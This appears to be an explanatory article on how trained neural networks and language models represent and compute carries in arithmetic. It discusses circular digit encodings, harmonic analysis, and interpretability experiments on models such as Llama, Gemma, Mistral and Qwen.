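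On Levy and Geva's circle for the tens digit, 27 is at 72° and 15 is at 36°. Rotating the first point by the second angle gives 108°, the position of 3. But 27 + 15 is 42, so the network must turn the point another 36° to reach 4. It must add this extra turn only when the units carry.

The hour hand of a clock shows the same difference. A hand that jumps on the hour needs a signal from the minute hand, but an ordinary hand moves continuously. At 2:50 it is 85° from the top. Adding 1 hour and 20 minutes turns it another 40° to 125°, which is 4:10, without anyone counting the minutes separately.

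The circle of period 100 still doesn't record full turns. The phases of 70 and 50 add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the position of 20. So each circle includes the carries from lower places but loses the carry into the next place up.

### Reading out the tens digit

The carry is a problem again when the network computes the tens digit from the circle of period 100. The phase of 42 is 4.2 steps of 36°, and the tens digit is the whole-number part, 4. Dropping the fraction requires another comparison, this time of the point's position with the boundary between one ten and the next.

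For 39 + 1, the exact phase of the answer is 144°, but small errors could leave the point at about 141.8°, the position of 39.4. Cutting off the units then gives a tens digit of 3. If the circle of period 10 correctly gives a last digit of 0, the network outputs 30, so an error of 0.6 in the coarse value becomes an error of 10 in the answer.

The last digit can prevent this if the network uses it before deciding on the tens. Among the numbers that end in 0, 40 is only 0.6 away from 39.4, while 30 is 9.4 away, so the answer must be 40. For a coarse value m and a last digit u, the calculation is

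$$n=u+10\times\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{m-u}{10}\right)$$

where "round" means to the nearest whole number. Here it rounds 3.94 to 4. The robust Chinese remainder theorem recovers whole turns in the same way, and the tens digit is the number of whole turns that n makes on the circle of period 10.

This lets the coarse value be much less accurate. If the network cuts off the units, the best place for the boundary is halfway between 39 and 40, so the coarse value can be off by almost 0.5, or 1.8° on the circle, without causing an error. If the network instead chooses the nearest number with the right ending, the value can be off by almost 5, or 18°.

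On a circle of radius 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each coordinate, cutting off the units gives the wrong tens digit for about 38% of numbers ending in 0 or 9, 17% of those ending in 1 or 8, and less than 1% of those ending in 4 or 5. The average error rate is about one number in eight. Using a reliable last digit to correct the coarse value lowers it to 0.2%, the rate for the code with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

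Adding the cosines for periods 10 and 100 applies this correction without a separate step. If the last digit is 0 and the coarse value is 39.4, the candidates 30 and 40 both score 1 for period 10. For period 100, the score is 0.83 for 30 and 0.999 for 40.

GPT-J's mistakes also suggest that it doesn't simply cut off the units. If it did, answers that are 10 too low would mostly occur for sums ending in 0, 1 or 2, just above a boundary. Most of these sums involve a carry, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant link between carries and errors of −10.

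A network may sometimes need the carry itself. Once the last digit of the sum is known, a circle of period 20 can reveal the carry by showing whether the tens digit is even or odd. In 27 + 15, the tens digits are 2 and 1, so without a carry the tens digit of the sum would be odd. The sum lies at 36° on the circle, the position of 2, so its tens digit is even and there must have been a carry. An odd tens digit would put the sum at 12, on the opposite side of the circle, so only a large error could confuse the two. Engineers use a similar parity check to compare numbers represented as lists of remainders.

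### Why a carry is not a single rotation

The formula for the carry uses the digits x, y and s as ordinary quantities, but a circle stores only their cosines and sines. To use the formula, a network would have to turn each angle back into the size of a digit. This is difficult because the digit climbs from 0 to 9 in equal steps as the angle increases, then drops straight back to 0, and a single cosine or sine changes too smoothly to follow that drop.

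Any function of a residue is a sum of waves that complete whole numbers of turns over one cycle, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. For last digits these waves are the *harmonics* of the circle of period 10. The harmonic with number k turns k times as fast as the circle itself, so its period is 10/k. To find how strongly it contributes to the digit d, we average d times the wave over the ten digits:

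$$\frac1{10}\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,z^{d},\qquad z=e^{-i\,36^\circ k}$$

Call the sum S. Multiplying S by z − 1 cancels most of its terms and leaves 9z¹⁰ minus the sum of z, z², and so on up to z⁹. Since z¹⁰ = 1, the first term is 9. The ten powers from z⁰ to z⁹ are evenly spread around the circle and add up to 0, so the nine that we subtract add up to −1. This gives (z − 1)S = 10, and the average is 1/(z − 1). The distance between z and 1 is that between two points k steps apart on the circle of period 10, which is 2 sin(18° × k). The size of the harmonic is therefore

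$$\frac{1}{2\sin(18^\circ\times k)}$$

and the complete formula for the digit is

$$d=\frac92-\sum_{k=1}^{9}\frac{\sin\bigl(36^\circ k\,(d+\tfrac12)\bigr)}{2\sin(18^\circ k)}$$

For d = 0, each of the nine fractions equals ½, so they cancel the 9/2 exactly. None of the sizes is zero, so an exact reading needs every harmonic. Harmonics k and 10 − k make equal contributions on the ten digits, which leaves five different periods:

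| k | Period | Size of each | Share of the digit's variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 10 | 1.62 | 63% |
| 2 and 8 | 5 | 0.85 | 18% |
| 3 and 7 | 3⅓ | 0.62 | 9% |
| 4 and 6 | 2½ | 0.53 | 7% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 3% |

The periods 10, 5 and 2, which are common in language models, account for about 84% of the variation, but the best linear reading from these three circles is still inaccurate. It gives 2 for the digit 0 and about 0.76 for both 1 and 2.

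Addition modulo 10 is easier because each harmonic of the sum depends only on the same harmonic of the two numbers. One rotation on the circle of period 10 therefore gives the last digit, s. The carry is (x + y − s)/10, so it contains every harmonic of all three digits. Its constant term is (4.5 + 4.5 − 4.5)/10 = 0.45, the proportion of digit pairs that carry.

A network doesn't have to read the carry exactly, though, because it can also apply a threshold. The table shows what happens if we estimate all three digits from only some of the periods and put the estimates into the formula for the carry:

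| Periods used | Highest estimate without a carry | Lowest estimate with a carry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 2, 5, 10 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 2, 2½, 3⅓, 5, 10 | 0 | 1 |

The circle of period 10 alone separates the two cases, but the gap is so narrow that a little noise would close it. Adding periods 2 and 5 makes the gap about seven times as wide. These harmonics make the carry more reliable, but determining whether to carry still requires a threshold, which no rotation can provide.

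If the digits lie on a line, two ReLU neurons are enough. The expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-9)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-10)$$

is 0 when x + y is 9 or less and 1 when it is 10 or more. A line makes the carry as simple as a circle makes the last digit. It still has to separate 9 from 10, so the errors in the two digits must together stay below 0.5 if the network sets its threshold halfway between them.

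### Are some carry rules easier to learn?

Different sets of digits lead to different carry rules, and Dawes and colleagues tested which rules neural networks learn best. For two-digit numbers in base b, they count b^(b−2) rules that describe the ordinary integers under other labels. That makes 3 rules in base 3, 16 in base 4 and 125 in base 5. In base 10 there would be 100 million.

Some rules carry the same number every time they carry. The ordinary rule carries 1, but in base 5 a rule can also carry 2 if we count in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. Other rules carry different numbers for different pairs of digits. In base 3, for example, the rule for the balanced digits −1, 0 and 1 carries 1 for 1 + 1 and −1 for −1 + (−1). Many rules that carry different numbers work for two digits but fail for longer numbers. With one of the base-4 rules, adding 1, 2 and 3 as three-digit numbers gives 322 or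 022, depending on which two we add first.

Dawes and colleagues trained a separate network on each rule in bases 3, 4 and 5, and repeated the training from ten random starting points. Each network was a small recurrent model, a single-layer GRU whose memory held only b numbers. Starting with the units, it received one digit from each summand at a time, encoded as a one-hot vector, and had to produce the resulting digit before seeing the next pair. The researchers trained the networks on every pair of three-digit numbers, then tested them on numbers of up to ten digits.

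The networks learned the rules with a single carry value best. After training only on three-digit numbers, they applied these rules nearly perfectly to six-digit numbers and remained accurate up to ten digits. They did next best on a small group of rules with several carry values, including the balanced rule in base 3, and much worse on the rest. Balanced digits need the fewest carries, but the balanced rule was not the easiest to learn.

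The researchers also compared accuracy on six-digit numbers with three properties of the rules. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 or −1 when two quantities put the rules in exactly the same or the opposite order:

| Property of the rule | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| How often three numbers give the same total however we group them | 0.89 |
| How intricate the boundaries in the table of carries are | −0.87 |
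| How often the rule carries | −0.66 |

These properties are related, so the correlations don't show which one makes a rule hard to learn. The amount a network has to store may also matter. With a single carry value, it only needs to store whether there was a carry, but with several it also needs to store which one. Dawes and colleagues suggest that varying carry values give a network less practice with each.

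A further experiment replaced the one-hot vectors with overlapping vectors that arranged the digits in a circle, so that each digit resembled its neighbours. In base 5, for example, 0 was as close to 4 as to 1. Networks learned the rules that carry 1 or 4 faster than those that carry 2 or 3 when the digits were in their usual order, and more slowly when the order was 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. A circular code therefore helps a network learn to carry if the order of the digits matches the carry rule.

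In one-hot vectors, every harmonic has the same size. In the overlapping vectors, the circle of period 5 is about 2.6 times as large as its faster harmonic, of period 2½. The formula for a base-5 digit's value also gives the slower wave more weight, which may partly explain why the matching order helped.

The networks had an important advantage over most language models because they received the digits from right to left, so each carry was available just before they needed it. Dawes and colleagues consider it much harder to learn from the usual format, which gives one whole number after the other, with the highest digit first. A model that writes 42 digit by digit in this format must compute the carry from 7 + 5 before it writes the 4.

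## How do trained networks deal with carries?

To choose the first digit of 27 + 15 = 42, a model could compute the carry from 7 + 5 separately and add it to the tens. It could also estimate the whole sum precisely enough to place it above 40, without computing the carry separately. Or it could use part of the problem and guess the rest. Researchers have found some evidence for each method in experiments on trained networks, and how a network reads and writes numbers seems to affect which one it uses.

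### Does the carry travel with the units digit?

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that handle a single digit of the answer. They gave Llama 3 8B and three other models sums of three-digit numbers in which no column carried. For each MLP neuron, they measured how well its activity separated the problems by the pair of digits in one column. A neuron that responds similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 probably works on the units, because all three contain 7 + 1. The neurons that scored above a threshold formed the "circuit" for that column. In Llama 3 8B, on average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of these circuits.

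The researchers then copied the activity of one circuit from another problem, in layers 15 to 24. Copying the units circuit from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units circuit raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, and the model switched to that answer in 51% of cases. It switched in 33% of cases for the tens circuit and 68.5% for the hundreds circuit. The circuits influence their own digits, but they aren't cleanly separated. Swapping the units circuit lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 points, and 11 points went to answers that also took their tens digit from the other problem.

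To test whether the units circuit also sends the carry to the tens, researchers copied it from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries, into 347 + 231 = 578. If it does send the carry, the model should answer 582. If it only determines the last digit, the model should answer 572. Over 200 pairs of problems, the probability of answers like 572 rose most, and that of answers like 582 rose much less. The result was the same for the tens circuit, where copying from 347 + 482 = 829 favoured 528 over 628.

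So the carry doesn't reach the tens through the neurons that produce the last digit, but the experiment doesn't show where it does come from. By layer 16, attention has brought both whole numbers to the final token, so the neurons for the tens can use the units of 347 and 231 directly, and those units still don't produce a carry. The researchers also chose the circuits using only problems without carries, which would have excluded any neuron that responds only to a carry. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry.

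The result counts against one simple version of the coarse estimate. Suppose Llama kept a rough value near 578 and output the closest number with the new last digit. It would output 582, which is 4 away, rather than 572, which is 6 away. Across random problems of this kind, it would output the number with the carry about half the time. Llama produced the number without the carry clearly more often, which suggests that the neurons for the tens had already fixed the tens digit at 7.

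### A carry variable that may only be the tens digit

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables inside a model, tests for an explicit carry. If a model follows the schoolbook procedure and stores the carry, replacing its value in 17 + 25 with the value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The tests used five ways of choosing what to copy, including distributed alignment search, on Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B.

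Half of the pairs were random. The other half differed in the carry but matched in most other respects, such as 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82, where the tens digits being added are the same and both answers end in 2.

At the best layer, distributed alignment search produced the expected answer 65% of the time in Llama, compared with 45% for copying the whole state. No method exceeded 44% in Gemma, which the researchers described as chance level. On the matched pairs alone, a carry variable seemed to appear in Llama's middle layers, at the last token. But in these pairs, copying the carry has the same effect as copying the tens digit of the answer. For example, removing the carry from 17 + 75 changes the answer from 92 to 82, as does replacing the 9 with the 8 from the other problem's answer.

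Testing on random pairs of sums can distinguish a carry from the tens digit of the answer. For example, copying the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should give 32, while copying the tens digit of 77 should give 72. The search for a carry failed completely on random pairs, so Mueller and colleagues think the apparent carry was probably the tens digit of the answer.

They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that linear directions can't isolate. A model that adds on a circle of period 100 would not need a carry variable, because the rotation already includes the carry. The failed search fits this account but is weak evidence for any particular alternative.

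Probes can nevertheless read the carry easily. *Addition in Four Movements* reports that linear probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct detected carries in the units, tens and hundreds of three-digit sums. Their accuracy began to rise around layer 14 and was close to 100% by layer 19. Probes for the sum itself became nearly perfect over the same layers. The probes' success is compatible with the failed search, because a state that contains the summands and their sum also contains enough information to determine the carry, whether or not the model uses it.

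### Looking one column ahead

The clearest evidence for guessing comes from models that write one digit per token. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied two such models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, along with Llama 3 8B, which writes a three-digit answer as one token. In 147 + 255 = 402, Mistral and Gemma must write the 4 first. The tens digits add up to 9, so whether the hundreds receive a carry depends on the units.

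The researchers trained linear probes on the state from which each model predicts the hundreds digit. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes identified the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but they identified the tens digit considerably more often. *Modular Arithmetic* reports a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B, which also generates numbers one digit at a time. When predicting the hundreds digit, the model has a large circuit for that digit, a circuit for the tens digit that is large only in layers 28 to 31, and none for the units digit.

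Baeumel and colleagues propose that the models look only one column ahead. If that column adds up to 8 or less, it can't produce a carry. If it adds up to 10 or more, it must produce one. If it adds up to 9, the models have to guess. To test this rule, they wrote five sets of 100 problems that cover the different ways a carry can or can't reach the hundreds. The table gives the percentage of problems in which each model got the hundreds digit right:

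| Carries | Example | Last two digits add up to | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 231 + 124 | 55 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Units only | 236 + 125 | 61 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Units, then tens | 246 + 155 | 101 | 77 | 81 | 100 |
| Tens only | 252 + 163 | 115 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| None, but tens add up to 9 | 256 + 142 | 98 | 71 | 86 | 100 |

Mistral and Gemma make nearly all their mistakes where the rule predicts them. They must still have some information about the units, because both score between 71% and 86% on both difficult sets. Random guessing would be right about half the time, and a fixed answer would get everything right on one set and everything wrong on the other.

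The overall accuracy suggests the same thing once we correct the figure it is compared with. A model that flipped a coin whenever two digits summed to 9 would get about 95% right, because 9 is the most common sum, produced by 10 of the 100 pairs of digits. Baeumel and colleagues treat the 19 possible sums as equally likely, which gives an expected accuracy of 97.4%, close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma and the 94.6% for Mistral. When the prompt included one solved example, Gemma reached 98.0% and Mistral 97.5%, both above the 95% expected from guessing.

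The rule predicts more errors as more numbers are added. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3. If the next column adds up to 28, it may pass on 2 or 3, depending on the carry it receives. For random digits and up to ten numbers, the next column alone doesn't determine the carry in k − 1 out of 10 cases, where k is how many numbers are added. Flipping a coin in those cases gives an overall accuracy of 95% with two numbers, 85% with four and 55% with ten. The researchers again count all column sums as equally likely, so their figures differ slightly. They report that Mistral and Gemma's accuracy on the first digit follows the predicted decline well when the prompt includes an example, but falls somewhat below it for eight or more numbers.

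### A guess or a coarse value?

In the difficult problems in the table, the two-digit endings of the numbers being added also sum to almost exactly 100. A model with only a rough estimate of this sum would have trouble deciding whether to carry when it is 98 or 101, but little trouble when it is 55 or 115. It would do better than chance, because sums like 90 and 108 are easier to classify than 99 and 100. It also wouldn't need a readable units digit, which fits the probes' poor results.

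Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found evidence for such an estimate in Qwen3-4B. They gave it 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers, so the carry into a column could be 0, 1 or 2. Their *carry potential* adds up everything to the right of a column, measured in units of that column:

$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\cdots$$

where r₁ is the sum of the digits one place to the right, r₂ the sum two places to the right, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 246 + 155, the potential is 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01, so the carry is 1. For 256 + 142 it is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98, so the carry is 0.

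Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds it. If so, mistakes should be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare in between. They report that Qwen's errors follow this pattern. A typical mistake is off by one in a single digit, as we would expect if the model adds the column correctly but uses the wrong carry.

They also plotted the final layer's state just before the model wrote the fifth digit. The states form ten clusters, one for each digit the model writes, and each cluster divides into strands according to the incoming carry. States with the same column sum form a path through neighbouring clusters. If the column adds up to 1, for example, the path runs from 1 to 2 to 3 as the carry increases. A state with a potential of 0.9 lies closer to the next cluster than one with a potential of 0.1. The states that lead to wrong answers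 mostly lie between clusters.

The plot is weaker evidence than the pattern of errors. A model that gives 1 and 2 similar probabilities, for any reason, will have a final-layer state between the two clusters. The plot therefore doesn't show that Qwen calculates a continuous value in earlier layers, although the link between Φ and how evenly the probabilities are split is hard to explain otherwise.

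The researchers could also correct some wrong answers by using probes to read the column sum and carry potential from the model's state, then checking whether the two agreed with the digit. This doesn't fit well with their account of the noise, because if the estimate had crossed the threshold, a probe reading it should give the same wrong carry. The correction can work only if the state contains a better estimate than the one the model used, or if the mistake happens during rounding.

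A direct comparison of the two explanations would use problems for which they predict different results. In 149 + 249 = 398, the tens add up to 8, so a model that looks one column ahead can rule out a carry into the hundreds. But the last two digits add up to 98, which a coarse estimate could mistake for 100. In 290 + 300 = 590, the tens add up to 9, which the lookahead rule can't resolve, while a coarse estimate of 90 is well below 100. The five sets of problems contain few cases of the first kind, and results for the second kind aren't reported separately.

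The decline in accuracy with more summands somewhat favours the lookahead rule. The last two digits of a sum of random numbers are equally likely to be anything from 00 to 99, however many numbers we add, so a coarse estimate with a fixed error would go wrong as often with two numbers as with eight. If each summand added its own independent error, going from two numbers to eight would double the noise and roughly double the mistakes. Under the coin-flip rule, mistakes would rise sevenfold, from 5% to 35%. Still, a model may read each number less accurately when there are more of them, or make mistakes in adding the column itself. Qwen is also a different model, so each explanation could be right for the network it describes.

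### Carry values on a ring

Small networks trained only on arithmetic give better evidence for explicit carries. Quirke and Barez (2024) identified separate parts for carrying in transformers trained on addition. Their work is one of the starting points for *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026). *Addition in Four Movements* cites a similar result by Kruthoff (2024), in which a two-layer transformer learned to add the columns in one layer and manage the carries in the other.

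Satariyan and colleagues studied multiplication, where carries can be much larger than 1. In 27 × 15, the units give 7 × 5 = 35, so we write 5 and carry 3. The tens give 2 × 5 + 7 × 1 = 17, and adding the carry makes 20, so we write 0 and carry 2. The hundreds give 2 × 1 = 2, and adding the carry makes 4, so the answer is 405. With four-digit numbers, the carries in their data go up to 30.

Six-layer transformers with about 4.8 million parameters were trained on a million products of four-digit numbers. They had to write the answer directly, with the highest digit first. Three networks trained with a space between neighbouring digits got 89%, 80% and 78% of new products exactly right. The one network trained without spaces got only 1%. Even after twice as many training steps, it had not learned the middle digits, which depend on the most digit products and the largest carries.

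A transformer predicts each token from the position before it. When spaces separate the digits, the network therefore predicts each digit from a position that holds a space. Without spaces, the same state must represent one digit and predict the next. The researchers think spaces help because they remove this double role, but spaces also give the network more positions to compute with and may help it line up the columns. The researchers haven't yet tested these explanations separately, and the comparison includes only one network without spaces.

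To see what the network stores at the spaces, they took the states at each position and layer and found the directions in which those states varied most. For each column of the answer, the states formed a ring. They then applied a diffusion map, which arranges points by which ones lie close together, to the states for the thousands digit after the fourth layer. The points were ordered around the ring by their carry. Problems without carries filled only a short arc of the ring, while problems with carries in seven columns filled nearly all of it. After the last layer, the same states formed groups according to the digit the network was about to write.

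The researchers used patching to test whether the network uses the ring or whether it could be a by-product. They took a problem with a carry of 10 into the thousands and replaced its state at the relevant space with the state from a problem with a carry of 5. The two problems had the same column sum wherever possible. If that sum is 24, the first problem has a total of 34 and a thousands digit of 4, while the second has a total of 29 and a thousands digit of 9. Copying the state should therefore change the 4 to a 9.

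Copying the state at this position gave the expected digit 46% of the time after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Copying any other position at these depths had almost no effect. Varying the difference between the two carries shifted the thousands digit by the right amount in 95% to 100% of cases. Copying this state changed the answer even though later layers could still read the rest of the problem, so the network does use it.

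The experiment doesn't show what the copied state contains. Because the two problems have the same column sum, it could hold the carry of 5, the total of 29, or, in the later layers, perhaps the digit 9. Satariyan and colleagues point out that pairs with different column sums could separate the carry from the total. The order of the points around the ring suggests that the state holds the carry, but that evidence is only correlational.

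The carry also doesn't always arrive in the same way. For the ten-thousands digit, copying the state at that digit's own space had no effect until after the fifth layer, and then worked only 15% of the time. Copying the state at the space before the next higher digit worked in 36% to 39% of cases in the third and fourth layers. The network writes that higher digit first and needs the same carry for it, so it seems to assemble the carry there and pass it along. The researchers haven't identified the attention heads that do this.

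Most of the remaining mistakes are off-by-one errors in the two middle digits. A carry that is one too large or too small would cause this. A small error in an angle would too, because the network also arranges the digits 0 to 9 in a circle.

Satariyan and colleagues see no conflict with the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in large language models, because the training data of those models never required systematic carrying. This is plausible, but their network also had a different task and a free position before every digit. Determining which of these differences matters would require a network trained on addition in both formats.

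### How tokens and writing order change the problem

Llama 3 got every cascade in the table right because it predicts 402 as a single token instead of writing the 4 first, so all the carries stay inside one prediction. In models like this, a carry crosses from one token to another only at multiples of 1,000.

Baeumel and colleagues had Llama 3 add six-digit numbers, which it reads and writes as two three-digit tokens. In 111,721 + 111,435 = 223,156, the hundreds carry directly into the thousands. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the hundreds add up to 9 and carry only because the tens do. Llama must write 223 before 016, and its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on problems like the second.

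If Llama looked ahead by a whole token, the carry would be uncertain only when the two lower groups added up to exactly 999, which happens for one pair in 1,000. Its difficulty with 382 + 634 suggests that it looks ahead by one digit instead, even though it processes numbers in three-digit groups. But these two groups add up to 1,016, only 1.6% above the carry boundary of 1,000, so a coarse estimate of the sum would explain the result equally well.

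How a tokeniser groups digits also matters. If it starts from the left, 1627 becomes 162 and 7, while 27815 becomes 278 and 15, so the groups cover different columns. Baeumel and colleagues cite Singh and Strouse (2024), who found that models do arithmetic better when the groups start from the right.

Writing the lowest digit first removes the need to look ahead. For 246 + 155, a model would write 1, then 0, then 4. The carry into the hundreds can be worked out from the tens column, where the digits are 4 and 5 and the model has already written 0. Since 4 + 5 is 9, the 0 means that a carry came in and another goes out, whereas a 9 would have meant that there was no carry. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) uses this argument for 32-digit addition in masked diffusion models, which start with the whole answer blank and can fill in its digits in different orders. However long the cascade is, each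 carry can be worked out from the column to its right. But because the model relies on digits it has already written, one wrong digit can produce a wrong carry in the next column.

Long cascades are rare in random problems, because the chance that four given columns all add up to 9 is only 1 in 10,000. A model can therefore score well on random sums without handling long cascades, so *The Confidence Shortcut* uses separate test problems with cascades of at least 4, 12, 20, 24 or 28 columns.

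### Do the failures persist when the model writes out its steps?

A model that writes out its steps can write the carry down as text. It can record that the units 6 + 5 make 11, write 1 and carry 1, then add 4 + 5 + 1 for the tens. It no longer has to hold the carry in its internal state or infer it from the answer, and it needs to attend to only one column at a time.

In the multiplication experiments, Satariyan and colleagues' network reached 100% accuracy after 13,000 training steps when it could write out its working, while the best network that answered directly reached 89% after 100,000. The same small network could learn every individual step of the calculation, so the difficulty with carries came from doing the whole calculation before writing the answer.

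That network learned the written procedure from examples made for the purpose, whereas a language model has to apply it reliably to a problem it may normally answer without writing out the steps. The carry it writes down must also influence the next step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests this with four-digit sums written out from right to left, changing the incoming carry while keeping the rest of the arithmetic fixed. In a column such as 6 + 8 + 1, it also compares how strongly a model's state favours 14 (the total without the carry) and 15 (the total with it), before and after the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

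In the lookahead study, Baeumel and colleagues tested only direct answers and left ways of overcoming the limit to future work. They call the limit an inherent weakness of current language models, but three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters aren't enough evidence for that claim, and they acknowledge that larger models may look further ahead. The newest language model in these carry experiments, Qwen3-4B, dates from 2025. We therefore can't infer from these error rates how often the largest models of 2026 miss a cascade, whether they answer directly or work through the columns first.
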